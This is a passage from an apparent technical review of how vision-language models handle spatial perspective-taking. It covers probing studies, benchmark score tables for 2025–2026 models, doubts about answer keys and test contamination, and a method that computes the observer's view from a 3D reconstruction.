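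Researchers test whether a model has lost information with a probe, a small program trained to predict a property from the model's internal numbers. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026), in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, rotated pictures within their own plane and asked four open models for the angle. LLaVA-OneVision gave the answer "90" for 149 of 180 versions of a picture of a dog, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave it for 142. Yet a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the encoder's numbers, recovered the rotation with an average error below 3 degrees.

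This shows that these encoders keep some information about rotation, but it is weaker evidence about facing direction. Gopinath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each set of pictures, using 80% of the angles and testing on the rest. The probe could therefore estimate an angle from versions of the same picture rotated a degree or two more or less. It did not have to recognise the orientation of a dog it had never seen. Tilting a dog within the picture is also different from turning it away from the camera.

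*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving (2026)* comes closer to testing facing direction. It reports that probes could recover a nearby bicycle's orientation from the vision encoder, especially in Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL. In Ovis2.5, probes at distances of 5 and 10 metres did well on the encoder but poorly on the language model's layers. This is consistent with the language model losing the orientation information, but the encoder probe used features pooled over a region of the image, so its input may have been easier or harder to decode than the language model's. For a smaller object, the signal was weak even in the encoder.

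Training gives stronger evidence than either set of probes. When Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with its vision encoder frozen, its arrows came within 30 degrees of the correct heading in 70% of the views of people, up from 4%. Learning the format alone should not produce that improvement, unless most people in the footage face the same way. The encoder must already have supplied much of the information about heading, and the language model learned to use it.

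### Viewpoint changes without pictures

Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, tested models with text alone. A text might say that you see a plant, turn 90 degrees left and see a bin, then turn 90 degrees right. The model must say what you see now. People got every question right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 48.7%, but Qwen3-VL-32B reached 96.6% when it could reason in writing first.

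Probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B recovered the direction and angle of each turn almost perfectly. They recovered the resulting heading less well, with results improving over roughly the first 20 of the model's 28 layers and then declining. The researchers also replaced the output of individual attention heads, the components that move information between words, to see which ones affected the answer. The few that did were mostly in the later layers, where some gathered the candidate objects and others selected one.

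Yang and colleagues conclude that the model works out the heading but fails to connect it with the object seen in that direction. Their results only partly support this, because the probes for heading were not very accurate at any layer. The model probably often gets the heading wrong too.

Further training on such texts raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 48.7% to 96.3%, but its score on SpinBench rose only from 44.8% to 47.3%. Learning to track turns described in words evidently did little to help the model track turns shown in pictures.

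### Where the evidence points

The evidence indicates that misreading the scene does not by itself explain the errors of models up to about 2025. Telling models which way the LEGO figure faced barely helped, and GPT-5 still made most of its errors when given the original relation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified which way a face was turned but reported the direction from the wrong viewpoint. These models often failed to use the information they had, though they also often misread the scene, as the turning car example shows.

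In the strongest models of 2026, errors seem to have shifted from the transformation toward reading the picture. GPT-6 Astra, for example, could do the transformation on a small sample of questions when given the true layout in writing, which suggests that its errors come from the picture-reading steps. Outside researchers cannot probe a closed model, so they don't know whether its encoder misses the information or its language model loses it.

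Researchers could still find out how often such a model has all the facts but fails to combine them. FlipSet tries to estimate this by multiplying average scores, which lucky guesses can distort. A better method would be to ask about the heading, the camera's view and the sitter's view for each picture, wording each question several ways, and count the pictures where the model consistently gets the first two right and the third wrong.

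## Positions that nobody in the picture occupies

The question "If I stand by the stove facing the television, is the sofa on my left?" describes an imagined viewpoint, as does OmniSpatial's question about entering a classroom. The stove gives the observer's position o, and the direction from the stove to the television gives the heading f, as with the person at the flower who faces the tree.

This is easier than the sofa question in that two positions fix the heading, so the model doesn't have to judge which way anything faces. But the stove, the television and the sofa may appear in different photographs or at different moments of a video, in which case the model must combine the views into one layout.

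Suppose a camera at (0,0) looks along +y and photographs a television 3 m ahead, at (0,3). The camera then turns 180° and takes a second photograph, which shows the stove 4 m ahead and the sofa 2 m ahead and 1 m to the right. Its forward vector is now (0,−1) and its right vector is (−1,0), so the stove is at (0,−4) and the sofa is at (−1,−2). For someone at the stove facing the television, the forward vector f is (0,1) and the right vector r is (1,0). Subtracting the stove's position from the sofa's gives (−1,2), so the sofa is 2 m ahead of this person and 1 m to the left, although it is on the right in the only photograph that shows it.

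The answer depends on knowing how far the camera turned. A model that treated the half-turn as a quarter-turn to the left would put the stove at (−4,0) and the sofa at (−2,1), and would answer that the sofa is 0.4 m to the observer's right. The turn is usually not given, so the model has to infer it from objects that appear in more than one picture.

### Rooms on video

SQA3D, published in 2023, was an early test of this kind. Systems read a description of where someone is in a scanned room and which way they face, then answer a question about that person's surroundings. The best system at the time scored 47%, compared with 90% for people.

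*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a test with over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor spaces. Its relative-direction questions take the same form as the one about the stove and offer two to four directions, so guessing would score about 36%. People scored between 94% and 100% on the layout tasks, which include relative direction, comparing distances and planning routes.

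The researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to explain 163 of its wrong answers. They attributed about 71% of the errors to spatial reasoning, in which the model misjudged a spatial relation or failed to change viewpoint, and most of the rest to vision or language. In one video, the camera pans right from a bed to a window. The model concluded that someone walking from the door to the bed would also turn right to face the window, but that person would turn left. This is an egocentric error, because the model relied on the camera's movement rather than the walker's viewpoint. The 71% figure is uncertain because a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

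Yang and colleagues also had the model place each room's objects on a 10 × 10 grid. The grid distance between neighbouring objects was right to within one square 64% of the time, but accuracy fell steeply for objects farther apart. The model seems to have worked out several small layouts without joining them correctly.

### Photographs from several positions

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views*, tested the joining of views with photographs. Their test, MindCube, has 21,154 questions about small groups of pictures, which the camera took in one of three ways:

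- **Rotation:** it turned on the spot.
- **Around:** it moved around a group of objects, some of which hide others from certain sides.
- **Among:** it circled a central object, so that each picture shows this object in front of a different neighbour.

Five people averaged 94.6% on a subset of 1,050 questions, and guessing would score about 32%. GPT-5 got 93% on Rotation, where the camera turns on the spot, but 42% on Around and 34% on Among, where the camera also changes position. In Rotation, every object keeps its direction from one fixed point, so the model only has to add up turns. In Around and Among, it has to line the pictures up using objects that appear in more than one of them. GPT-5 could evidently keep track of turns but had great trouble working out the layout of the scene.

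The overall ranking is less informative. It puts DeepSeek-VL2-Small first with 47.62%, just ahead of GPT-5 with 47.59%, but these two totals are not comparable. DeepSeek's total matches the average of its three part scores, weighted by each part's share of the full test, in which 86% of questions are of the Among type. The same weighting would give GPT-5 only about 38%.

Some MindCube questions take the perspective of an object with a clear front. In a breakdown of these questions, all 15 models scored higher on Level-1 than on Level-2. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, scored 49% and 32%. Part of the difference may arise because Level-1 questions, which ask about visibility, often have only two options.

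*SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, October 2026) includes a task that doesn't require the model to recognise which side of an object is its front. The model must imagine being one object, facing a second, and say in which direction a third lies. The first and last pictures in the series show different objects named in the question, and up to six pictures in between connect them. The table compares questions like this with questions about the camera's directions and about compass directions. Guessing would score about 25%, and the averages include questions in which something moves first.

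| Model | From the camera | From an object | By compass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 53.9% | 48.3% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.7% | 39.4% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38.5% | 24.0% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 39.3% | 16.2% | 31.7% |

All four models did worst from the object's position, although the question included the object's heading. Qwen3-VL-4B scored below chance, so its errors must have had a systematic cause.

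Removing the connecting pictures lowered six models' average score by 5.3 points on questions about compass directions but only 1.7 points on questions about an object's directions. This may be because the models got too few of the object questions right for the pictures to matter much.

### Scores in late 2026

The most recent scores on the three older tests come from *SpatialMind* (November 2026), a paper about a model with an added component for 3D geometry. The paper also gives scores for a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, before and after fine-tuning on spatial questions.

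| Test | People | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, relative direction | 94–100% | 50.3% | 47.2% | 43.2% | 50.3% | 79.7% |
| VSI-Bench, route planning | 94–100% | 38.1% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 30.9% | 38.7% |
| MindCube | 94.6% | 71.6% | 56.4% | 61.4% | 48.7% | 78.9% |
| SQA3D | 90% | 45.0% | 38.1% | 57.7% | 48.1% | 62.9% |

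Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna are cheaper than their makers' best models, so these scores don't measure what the leading models can do. Still, progress on relative direction looks slow, since LLaVA-Video-7B, an open model from 2024, scored 42.4%. The SQA3D scores are harder to trust. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored slightly below Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a much smaller and older model, which suggests that the scores depend partly on how a model words its answers.

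Fine-tuning helped much more on some questions than on others. Qwen3.5-4B gained 29 points on relative direction but only 8 on route planning, which also requires imagining oneself at different places in a room. A program can generate any number of relative-direction questions from a template, whereas people wrote the route-planning questions by hand. The larger version of the *SpatialMind* model reached 92.5% on relative direction and 46.9% on route planning.

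The same pattern is starker on MindCube. SpatialStack-5B's score rose from 41.5% to 94.5%, as high as people's, after the model was trained on a mixture that included MindCube questions. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on SpaceCast-Bench questions instead, its SpaceCast-Bench score rose from 34.0% to 65.7%, but its MindCube score went from 31.2% to 30.8%. If a model has been trained on questions from one of these tests, a high score on that test is therefore weak evidence that it can answer from imagined positions in general.

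SITE, a 2025 collection of about 8,100 questions, includes view-taking tasks in which models match a first-person view of a scene with a view from outside. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, tested models on SITE and seven other benchmarks. GPT-5 outscored people on SITE's questions about relations within a view, but across all eight benchmarks it remained well behind them on perspective-taking. *Show, Don't Tell* (July 2026) found that the gap between people and the best model was widest on its perspective task, at 51 points.

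### Drawing a map first

Drawing a map before answering might help a model that has trouble combining views. Wang and colleagues tested this on the 1,050-question subset with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, both as released and after fine-tuning. The maps are lists of objects with coordinates on a grid.

| What the model did | As released | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 37.8% | 52.7% |
| Reasoned in writing, then answered | 40.5% | 55.4% |
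| Drew a map, reasoned, then answered | 41.3% | 57.8% |
| Received the correct map, then answered | 32.0% | – |
| Received the correct map, reasoned, then answered | 41.4% | – |

Giving the released model the correct map made it less accurate when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it got only one more answer right out of 1,050 with the correct map than with a map it had drawn itself, even though only about 7% of its own maps had all the relations between objects right. It therefore seems very unlikely that the model used the maps' contents. The small gain over answering directly probably came from the written reasoning.

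Wang and colleagues emphasise the combination of map and reasoning, which gave the best results. Reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned model's score further, to 61.3% with a map and 59.1% without one. The map added about 2 points at each stage of training, and most of the improvement came from the training. Even the best version got only 29.5% on Rotation, where the released model had scored 34%.

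More accurate maps did not always lead to better answers. One version of the model learned to draw a map and then answer without further reasoning, while another learned to reason after drawing the map. The first got every relation right in 46% of its maps, compared with 35% for the second, but it answered fewer questions correctly (54.3% compared with 57.8%).

Maps helped Gemini 1.5 Pro on VSI-Bench's relative-distance questions. Drawing a map raised its score from 46% to 56%, and receiving a correct one raised it to 66%, or 78% on a finer grid. But these questions are about which things are closer together, which a map shows directly. To find what is on someone's left, the model also has to turn the map to match the direction the person is facing.

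### Theory of Space: the same rooms in text and in pictures

A model that moves around a building may answer badly because it didn't look in the right places, or because it made poor use of what it saw. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes. Its test places a model in three connected rooms with twelve objects, each facing north, south, east or west. The model can turn, walk to an object in view, and look at whatever lies within a 90-degree field of view. It explores for at most 20 steps, then answers questions. In a second condition, the model is given the record of a scripted explorer that has seen everything, so a poor choice of where to look can't explain the model's errors.

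Each building comes in two versions. Looking around returns a picture in one version, and in the other it returns text such as "chair is front-left and near", along with the direction each object faces.

Several of the nine kinds of question require a change of viewpoint. One asks what an observer would see from a given object, facing the way that object faces. Another gives the observer's coordinates and heading outright. These are the scores of three models that worked from the scripted explorer's record:

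| Model | From an object, text | From an object, pictures | From given coordinates, text | From given coordinates, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.2% | 35.0% | 94.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.7% | 36.3% | 85.7% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 33.5% | 59.2% | 44.7% |

Given text, GPT-5.2 and Gemini could work out where things were from a particular position in a building. Given pictures, they mostly failed the questions about objects, but did noticeably better when the question stated the heading. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in seeing which way objects face.

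The maps that models drew while exploring support this. With pictures, GPT-5.2 recorded the correct facing direction for 20% of objects and Gemini for 32%, while guessing among four directions would give 25%. With text, both exceeded 90%. The models were also slow to correct themselves. After the researchers secretly turned some objects and let the models look again, GPT-5.2 kept the old direction 69% of the time with pictures and 5.5% with text.

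When GPT-5.2 and Gemini explored for themselves, both scored 36.7% on the object questions in pictures, about the same as with the prepared record. In text, their scores fell to 70.5% and 79.2%. The Stanford AI Lab, which took part in the work, reports that models often moved on to each new door before they had fully explored a room. Better exploration would hardly have helped these models as long as they misread the objects' headings, though it matters for a model that can use what it finds.

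Three people who explored five buildings of each kind got 100% on the object questions with pictures and 82% with text. The sample is too small for precise figures, but people evidently do better with pictures than with text, while these models do worse.

### What the gap between text and pictures shows

The text version names the objects and gives each one's heading and rough position. The model still has to combine the observations and transform the viewpoint, so if it does well with text and badly with pictures, its main difficulty is probably extracting the layout from the pictures. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the true map as text, GPT-5.2 and Gemini scored about 95% over all the tasks in both versions.

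The comparison is flawed because the scripted explorer for the text version was more thorough than the one for pictures, but this accounts for little of the gap. When GPT-5.2 received text from the shorter route, it averaged 84% over all nine tasks, compared with 57% for pictures.

A small gap between text and picture scores doesn't mean that a model interprets pictures well, because it may fail with text too. GLM-4.6V, an open model, averaged 23% with text and 17% with pictures. SPACE, an earlier benchmark presented at a conference in 2025, also gives many of its tasks in both text and pictures, and the models of that time performed near chance on a number of them. Good information about a layout helps most when the model can already reason about it. In Li and colleagues' experiments, written 3D data about the scene raised the scores of closed models by 31 points and those of general-purpose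 open models by 11, while models specialised for spatial tasks lost 3.

The text also has to contain the geometry. When Wang and colleagues replaced MindCube's photographs with written descriptions, all three models did worse, even when the descriptions were detailed and focused on spatial relations. LLaVA-OneVision-7B fell from 47% to 36%. The descriptions covered each photograph separately, and the models had no other source for anything they left out or got wrong.

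### Floor plans and viewpoints

Leading models have become good at drawing floor plans from photographs. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, released in May 2026, an AI agent draws plans of 50 apartments in turn, each from about 20 photographs, and can keep notes from one apartment to the next. Scores run from 0 for a random plan to 1 for a perfect one. By late October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 0.586, the same as the human score, though the tie is approximate because people drew plans for only 12 of the apartments. Next were Gemini 4 Argon (0.544), Claude Opus 5.5 (0.512) and GPT-6 Astra (0.497). GPT-5.5, one of the best models when the test came out, scores 0.362.

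A model that achieves this could still fail the question about the stove. The plans show rooms and doors but not stoves or sofas, and half of the score depends on which rooms connect to which. The scoring also accepts a plan that is rotated or reflected. Rotation preserves left and right, but reflection swaps them for every observer, so a model that relied on a plan with full marks could get every left-right question wrong.

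Even with a complete and correct map, a model still has to convert positions into the observer's left and right. Compass directions don't require this step, and in SpaceCast-Bench the two closed models in the table scored about 10 points higher on them than on directions from an object. *From Hallucination to Grounding* (2026) found a similar pattern in two older models. Gemini 2.5 Flash built up the structure of a scene as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro did but scored 11 points lower on questions about it.

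Models differ in which of the two abilities holds them back. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly every question in Theory of Space once they had a correct map with the headings marked. Qwen2.5-VL-3B still got more than half of the questions wrong in the MindCube experiment when it was given correct maps with headings.

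## How current models score on public benchmarks

Most published scores for perspective-taking in single images come from ViewSpatial-Bench, 3DSRBench and the perspective-taking part of OmniSpatial. On questions about where things are from another observer's position, the better models of 2026 are right between about half and three-quarters of the time, which is well above chance and, where human scores exist, well below human performance.

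### The three tests

OmniSpatial's test set has 1,533 questions, 561 of them on perspective-taking. Judging by the published percentages, 102 of these use the camera's viewpoint, 376 use the viewpoint of an entity in the picture, and 83 use an imagined position. The pictures for this part come mainly from web searches. Six annotators, at first the researchers themselves, wrote the questions and checked one another's answers. The questions cover direction, number, size, order and distance. One question is about the order in which a teacher at the podium sees the front row of students, which is the reverse of the order in a picture taken from the back of the classroom.

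*ViewSpatial-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses everyday photographs from MS-COCO and indoor scenes from ScanNet, a collection of 3D room scans. Two of its five tasks use the camera's viewpoint. In the other three, the model must identify which way a person is looking relative to their own body, where something is from a person's position, and where something is from an imagined position. The imagined-position task uses several frames of a room, while the other four tasks use one picture per question and make up 4,607 of the roughly 5,700 questions, according to *GeoAnchor* (2026).

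A sample question is "If you stand at the bookshelf facing the window, where is the sofa?" In the scan, the bookshelf is at (1.2, 0.5), the window at (1.2, 3.5) and the sofa at (3.2, 1.5), so the sofa is 1 m ahead and 2 m to the right. That is 63 degrees clockwise from straight ahead, within the 22.5 to 67.5 degree range defined as "front-right". The other options are "left", "back" and "front-left". The rules exclude "right" and "front" because either would be nearly correct.

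Ma and colleagues annotated 2,100 questions about MS-COCO photographs and 672 about rendered rooms for 3DSRBench. Two of the benchmark's four categories are relevant to perspective-taking. The orientation category includes questions such as whether a bottle of water is to a man's left or right from his point of view, and the multi-object category includes questions about which side of one object faces another.

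| | OmniSpatial, perspective-taking | ViewSpatial-Bench | 3DSRBench, orientation / multi-object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of answers | people | 3D coordinates, an orientation program, people | people |
| Checking | annotators cross-check | people check computed answers | separate people take the test |
| Options | 2 or 4 | usually 4 | 2 or 4 |
| Chance level | about 25% | 26.3% | 16.8% / 20.1% |
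| People | 98.5% camera, 94.3% entity, 90.3% imagined | – | 97.7% / 94.9% |

Chance scores are low on 3DSRBench because a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for every order of the options. A guesser that chose the same answer in every order would score 41.7% on orientation questions and 45.0% on multi-object questions. These scores and the chance scores both fit a mix in which two-thirds of the orientation questions and four-fifths of the multi-object questions have two options and the rest have four.

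For the human scores on OmniSpatial, three people answered each question and the majority answer counted. If their errors were independent, a panel score of 94.3% would correspond to about 86% for one person, and 90.3% to about 81%. People tend to get the same questions wrong, so individual scores are probably between these estimates and the panel scores. The gap between the best model and an ordinary person is therefore likely to be smaller than the table suggests. ViewSpatial-Bench lists no human score beside the models' results, so it is unclear what a good score would be.

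### Results for models of 2026

Xiao and colleagues tested recent models on all three benchmarks as baselines for their own method. All models in the table reasoned before answering, and none had extra training for the tests.

| Model | OmniSpatial: camera | OmniSpatial: entity | OmniSpatial: imagined | 3DSRBench: orientation | 3DSRBench: multi-object | ViewSpatial: person's gaze | ViewSpatial: from a person |
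|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, medium effort | 81.4% | 55.9% | 53.0% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 45.1% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium effort | 83.3% | 49.7% | 45.8% | 60.0% | 55.3% | 47.0% | 70.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 84.3% | 48.1% | 45.8% | 43.2% | 46.8% | 51.5% | 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium effort | 80.4% | 42.6% | 49.4% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 51.3% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.2% | 47.1% | 44.6% | 48.2% | 48.7% | 56.2% | 65.5% |
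| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 74.3% | 34.5% | 39.5% | 38.3% | 44.1% | 60.4% | 43.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 67.8% | 34.2% | 40.2% | 27.7% | 38.3% | 57.6% | 42.4% |

On OmniSpatial, every model scores far higher when answering from the camera's viewpoint than from that of an entity in the scene. The gap is 26 points for GPT-5.6 Terra and 36 for Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort, but only 4 for people. Progress has been modest since OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, which scored 48.4% from an entity's viewpoint and 48.2% from an imagined position. Terra scores 7 and 5 points higher, respectively.

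Small differences in these columns mean little. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way with 376 questions, and about 11 points with 83. Terra's lead over Qwen3.5-9B on entity-centred questions is probably real, but the ranking on imagined positions could easily change with a new set of questions.

Whether a 3DSRBench score is better than chance depends on the scoring rule. Claude Sonnet 5's 34.9% on orientation would be about twice the chance level under the strict rule, but below chance if each question counted once.

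Sonnet's two rows show the effect of more thinking. High effort raised its score by 9 points on where things are from a person's position, by 8 on 3DSRBench orientation and by 6 on OmniSpatial's entity-centred questions. It made almost no difference on where a person is looking (51.3% and 51.5%). The score for imagined positions fell by 4 points, a difference of only three questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar pattern in *OmniSpatial* when instructed to think step by step. Its score rose from 31.9% to 35.9% on entity-centred questions and fell from 38.6% to 32.5% on imagined ones, a difference of five questions.

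This is roughly what we would expect if extra thinking helps a model carry out the viewpoint transformation but not perceive the image more accurately. Judging whether a head is turned to the left of the body depends mostly on perception and requires little reasoning.

### Newer models

There is less evidence on the newest models. *S-Mind* (Fu, Yu et al., 2026) reports ViewSpatial-Bench scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both at low effort. A search of recent papers in early December 2026 found no scores for Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5 on any of the three benchmarks.

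| Model | ViewSpatial: camera | ViewSpatial: person | ViewSpatial: overall | MindCube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 60.6% | 57.0% | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.5% | 61.2% | 56.0% | 83.9% |
| Hy4 | 53.9% | 57.6% | 55.8% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 55.9% | 59.8% | 57.9% | 78.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 54.4% | 56.1% | 55.2% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 54.9% | 54.7% | 54.8% | 67.9% |

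The best of these models score close to the human 94.6% on MindCube, which tests whether a model can combine information from several photographs. On the hardest part, where the camera circles a central object, GPT-6 Astra scored 78%, compared with 34% for the earlier GPT-5. On ViewSpatial-Bench, all six models score within about 3 points of one another. Models that differ so much on MindCube are unlikely to be equally good at taking a person's viewpoint, so something about ViewSpatial-Bench may be keeping their scores similar.

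GPT-5.6's scores are also a poor guide to GPT-6's. *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* (Yan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.9% and GPT-6 Astra 68.7% on BrickVision, a test that requires keeping track of visual details that are hard to describe in words. BrickVision doesn't test viewpoints, but the results show how much visual reasoning can improve between the two generations. Astra at higher effort might do considerably better on OmniSpatial than Terra did.

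### Perspective-taking compared with other spatial abilities

In EASI, Cai and colleagues compared models on eight spatial benchmarks. To make tests with different numbers of options comparable, they rescaled each score as (accuracy − chance) / (100% − chance), so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. In the November 2025 version, GPT-5 had the highest average of any model, 43, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 40. People averaged 86.

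EASI sorts the tasks into six abilities. GPT-5 reached human level on some tests of measurement and of relations within one view. On 18 perspective-taking tasks, people were far ahead of the best model, by as much as 80 points. GPT-5 also scored below chance on a test of 3D mental rotation, and the gap reached 68 points on tasks that combine several abilities, such as planning a route. Perspective-taking was therefore one of several serious weaknesses. EASI's definition of perspective-taking also includes matching pictures from different cameras, which doesn't involve another observer's left or right.

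On at least one benchmark, models in 2026 still trailed people by much more on perspective-taking than on world knowledge. City-Cube asks questions that require relating several views, and *SpatialSkill* (2026) reports that the best model it compared scored 51.9% on perspective-taking, while people scored 87.4%. On City-Cube's world-knowledge questions, the scores were 73.4% and 78.6%.

### When the camera gives the right answer

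Some benchmark questions have the same answer from both viewpoints, as with the sofa that faces away from the camera. Suppose this is true of 40% of the entity-centred questions in a test. A model that always answers from the camera's viewpoint and reads the picture correctly 84% of the time would score about 34% on the entity-centred questions from those alone. InternVL3.5-8B and GLM-4.6V-Flash score about the same on OmniSpatial.

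Questions about number, size or distance are particularly likely to have the same answer from different observers' positions. Two observers on opposite sides of a room disagree about left and right, but they may well see the same number of chairs.

3DSRBench, by Ma and colleagues, pairs pictures that give opposite answers to the same question and adds mirror images. Mirroring stops a model from scoring better just by favoring "left", but it doesn't reveal when a model answers from the camera's viewpoint. If a man faces the camera and a bottle is on the right of the picture, the bottle is on his left. In the mirror image, the bottle is on the left of the picture and on his right, so the camera's answer is wrong both times. If he faces away, the camera's answer is right both times. Only a separate score for questions where the two viewpoints give different answers would show which one a model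 uses.

### Answer keys that may be wrong

FlipSet's upright card and the lopsided answer key to the LEGO photographs showed that scores depend heavily on which answers a test counts as correct. In ViewSpatial-Bench, the answers to the task about where a person is looking deserve the most suspicion. Li and colleagues derived most of them by running Orient-Anything, a program that estimates which way things face, on the head and body separately and taking the difference. People then checked the results, concentrating on extreme angles. In a test by Xiao and colleagues, even a later version of the program was often wrong about which way people faced. The people in ViewSpatial-Bench fill more of the picture, which should help, but subtracting one estimate from the other combines the errors in both.

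The models' scores on this task are also strange. GLM-4.6V-Flash beats GPT-5.6 Terra by 15 points, despite trailing it by a wide margin on nearly everything else, and Kimi-VL, a small open model from 2025, scored 63%. This may be because most people in the photographs look straight ahead, so a model that tended to answer "front" would do well without examining the head.

Models may also use "front" or "left" differently from the answer key, which could explain why some scored below chance. When asked which way a person faced from the camera's viewpoint, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 13% and GPT-4o 20%, where chance was 26%. This task lowers the camera average, and is probably why models in 2025 averaged less on the camera tasks (33.2%) than on the person tasks (35.7%). Li and colleagues suggest instead that models may favour third-person viewpoints, but this is hard to reconcile with OmniSpatial,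 where the camera questions are much easier.

### Guessing from the words and learning the test

A model can often do better than chance without the picture, because some answers are more plausible than others. OmniSpatial tested two old text-only models on the questions alone. GPT-4 Turbo got 34.0% of the entity-centred questions right and 35.4% of the imagined ones. InternVL3.5-8B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, which had the pictures, did no better on the entity-centred questions. GPT-4 Turbo's score on those questions is 22 points below GPT-5.6 Terra's and 60 points below people's. It is a more informative baseline than chance (25%), because a model that scores 34% may not be using the picture at all.

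Scores can also rise because a model has trained on the test or on something close to it. OmniSpatial has a separate training set of 6,902 questions, which *SpatialCORE* (2026) used in full. Training on this set is legitimate for a model tested on OmniSpatial, but the set includes questions from ViewSpatial-Bench. According to *GeoAnchor*, Li and colleagues never released their own training data, so these questions presumably came from the public test. Any model trained on OmniSpatial's training set may therefore have seen some of ViewSpatial-Bench's answers.

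Training a model on questions made by the same procedure as a benchmark's can also raise its score on that benchmark, even if no test questions are copied. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on about 43,000 such questions. Its score on ViewSpatial-Bench rose from 36% to 82%, but its score on VSI-Bench's relative-direction questions rose by less than a point.

Results from different papers may not be comparable, even for the same model and questions. GPT-4.1 mini scored either 39% or 49% on OmniSpatial as a whole, depending on how it had to give its answer. Many of the models in the tables differ by less than that.

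### How an overall score can rise while perspective-taking does not

OmniSpatial's headline figure is an average over all 1,533 questions, of which only a quarter are entity-centred. Google's Gemma 3 models from 2025 show what this can hide. These are the numbers of correct answers, worked out from the published percentages:

| Part of OmniSpatial | Questions | Gemma 3 (4B) | Gemma 3 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|
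| Outside perspective-taking | 972 | 381 | 467 |
| Camera viewpoint | 102 | 61 | 66 |
| Entity-centred viewpoint | 376 | 136 | 126 |
| Imagined viewpoint | 83 | 32 | 27 |
| All | 1,533 | 610 (39.8%) | 686 (44.7%) |

The larger model's overall score is 5 points higher, but it answered ten fewer entity-centred questions and five fewer imagined ones correctly. Both drops are small enough to be chance, so perspective-taking seems to have stayed flat while other abilities improved. GPT-5 scored 59.9% overall on OmniSpatial in EASI, against 92.6% for people, but that score also includes other abilities, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5 handles perspective-taking.

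Averaging only the perspective-taking part doesn't solve the problem, because that part includes questions asked from the camera's viewpoint, which require no change of viewpoint. GLM-4.6V-Flash scores 6.5 points higher than InternVL3.5-8B on these camera questions, but only 0.3 points higher on questions asked from an entity's viewpoint. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would lead by 3.4 points, almost entirely because of the camera questions.

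GPT-6 Astra's 60.6% on the person half of ViewSpatial-Bench has the same weakness. It averages the doubtful task about where people are looking, a task about entity-centred directions, and a task about imagined positions. Astra could get the same average by doing well on entity-centred directions and poorly on the other two, or the reverse.

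## Computing the observer's view from a 3D sketch of the scene

Models answer questions from the camera's viewpoint much better than questions from anyone else's. A program can exploit this by measuring where things are in the scene, calculating their positions relative to the observer, and giving the model the resulting layout. Lee and colleagues built such a system, Abstract Perspective Change (APC), which needs no extra training.

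### From a photograph to coloured cubes

Take the sofa that faces the camera, with a lamp to its right in the picture, and the question "If I sit on the sofa, is the lamp on my left or my right?" APC handles it in six steps:

1. The vision-language model lists the things the question mentions, here the sofa and the lamp.
2. A detection program, GroundingDINO, finds candidates for each, and the model picks the best match from up to five cropped pictures.
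3. A segmentation program, SAM, marks the pixels that belong to each object, and another program, DepthPro, estimates how far away they are. APC discards pixels whose depth differs by more than 10% from the object's most common depth, then takes the median position of the rest. On the earlier floor plan, this puts the sofa at (0,4) and the lamp at (2,3).
4. Orient-Anything estimates which way each object faces. The sofa faces the camera.
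5. The model names the observer, choosing among the listed objects and the camera. APC then moves the coordinates into the sofa's frame, where the lamp is 1 m ahead and 2 m to the left.
6. The model strips the viewpoint from the question, leaving "Is the lamp on the left or the right?", and answers from the new layout.

APC can present the layout in two ways. The numbers version lists coordinates as text, with x to the right, y up and z forward, so the lamp is at (−2, 0, 1). The cube version draws a plain picture from the sofa's position, with one coloured cube per object, all the same size, and asks about "the red box" instead of the lamp. The lamp is 63 degrees from straight ahead, which is outside an ordinary camera's view, so APC rescales the coordinates to keep the cube in the picture.

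### The original results

Lee and colleagues tested APC on photographs from 3DSRBench and on COMFORT++, a set of rendered scenes based on COMFORT. In the left-right and distance scenes of COMFORT++, one of three objects serves as the observer. In the visibility scenes, a single object is either in front of the observer or out of view. In the facing scenes, the observer stands between two objects and faces one of them. Each task has 300 or 320 pictures. Under the strict scoring rule described earlier, random guessing would score 25% on average.

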